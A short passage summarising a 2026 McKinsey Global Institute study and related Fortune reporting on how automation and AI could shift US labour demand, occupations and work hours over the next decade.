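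MGI's latest update, *Workforce in motion* (Ramírez, Ellingrud and colleagues, 2026), was published on 29 September 2026 and concentrates on jobs. It estimates that automation could reduce US labour demand by the equivalent of 36 million jobs over the next decade, while growth could create demand for more than 40 million. About 11 million workers, or 7 percent of employees, might have to change occupation. Estrada (2026) reported in *Fortune* that the study also found AI could automate more than half of US work hours over the same decade, and about 80 percent in office and administrative support by 2035. If this means hours that employers will actually have automated, the United States would pass the halfway mark about ten years before the midpoint MGI gave for the world in 2023. High US wages could explain part of that lead.
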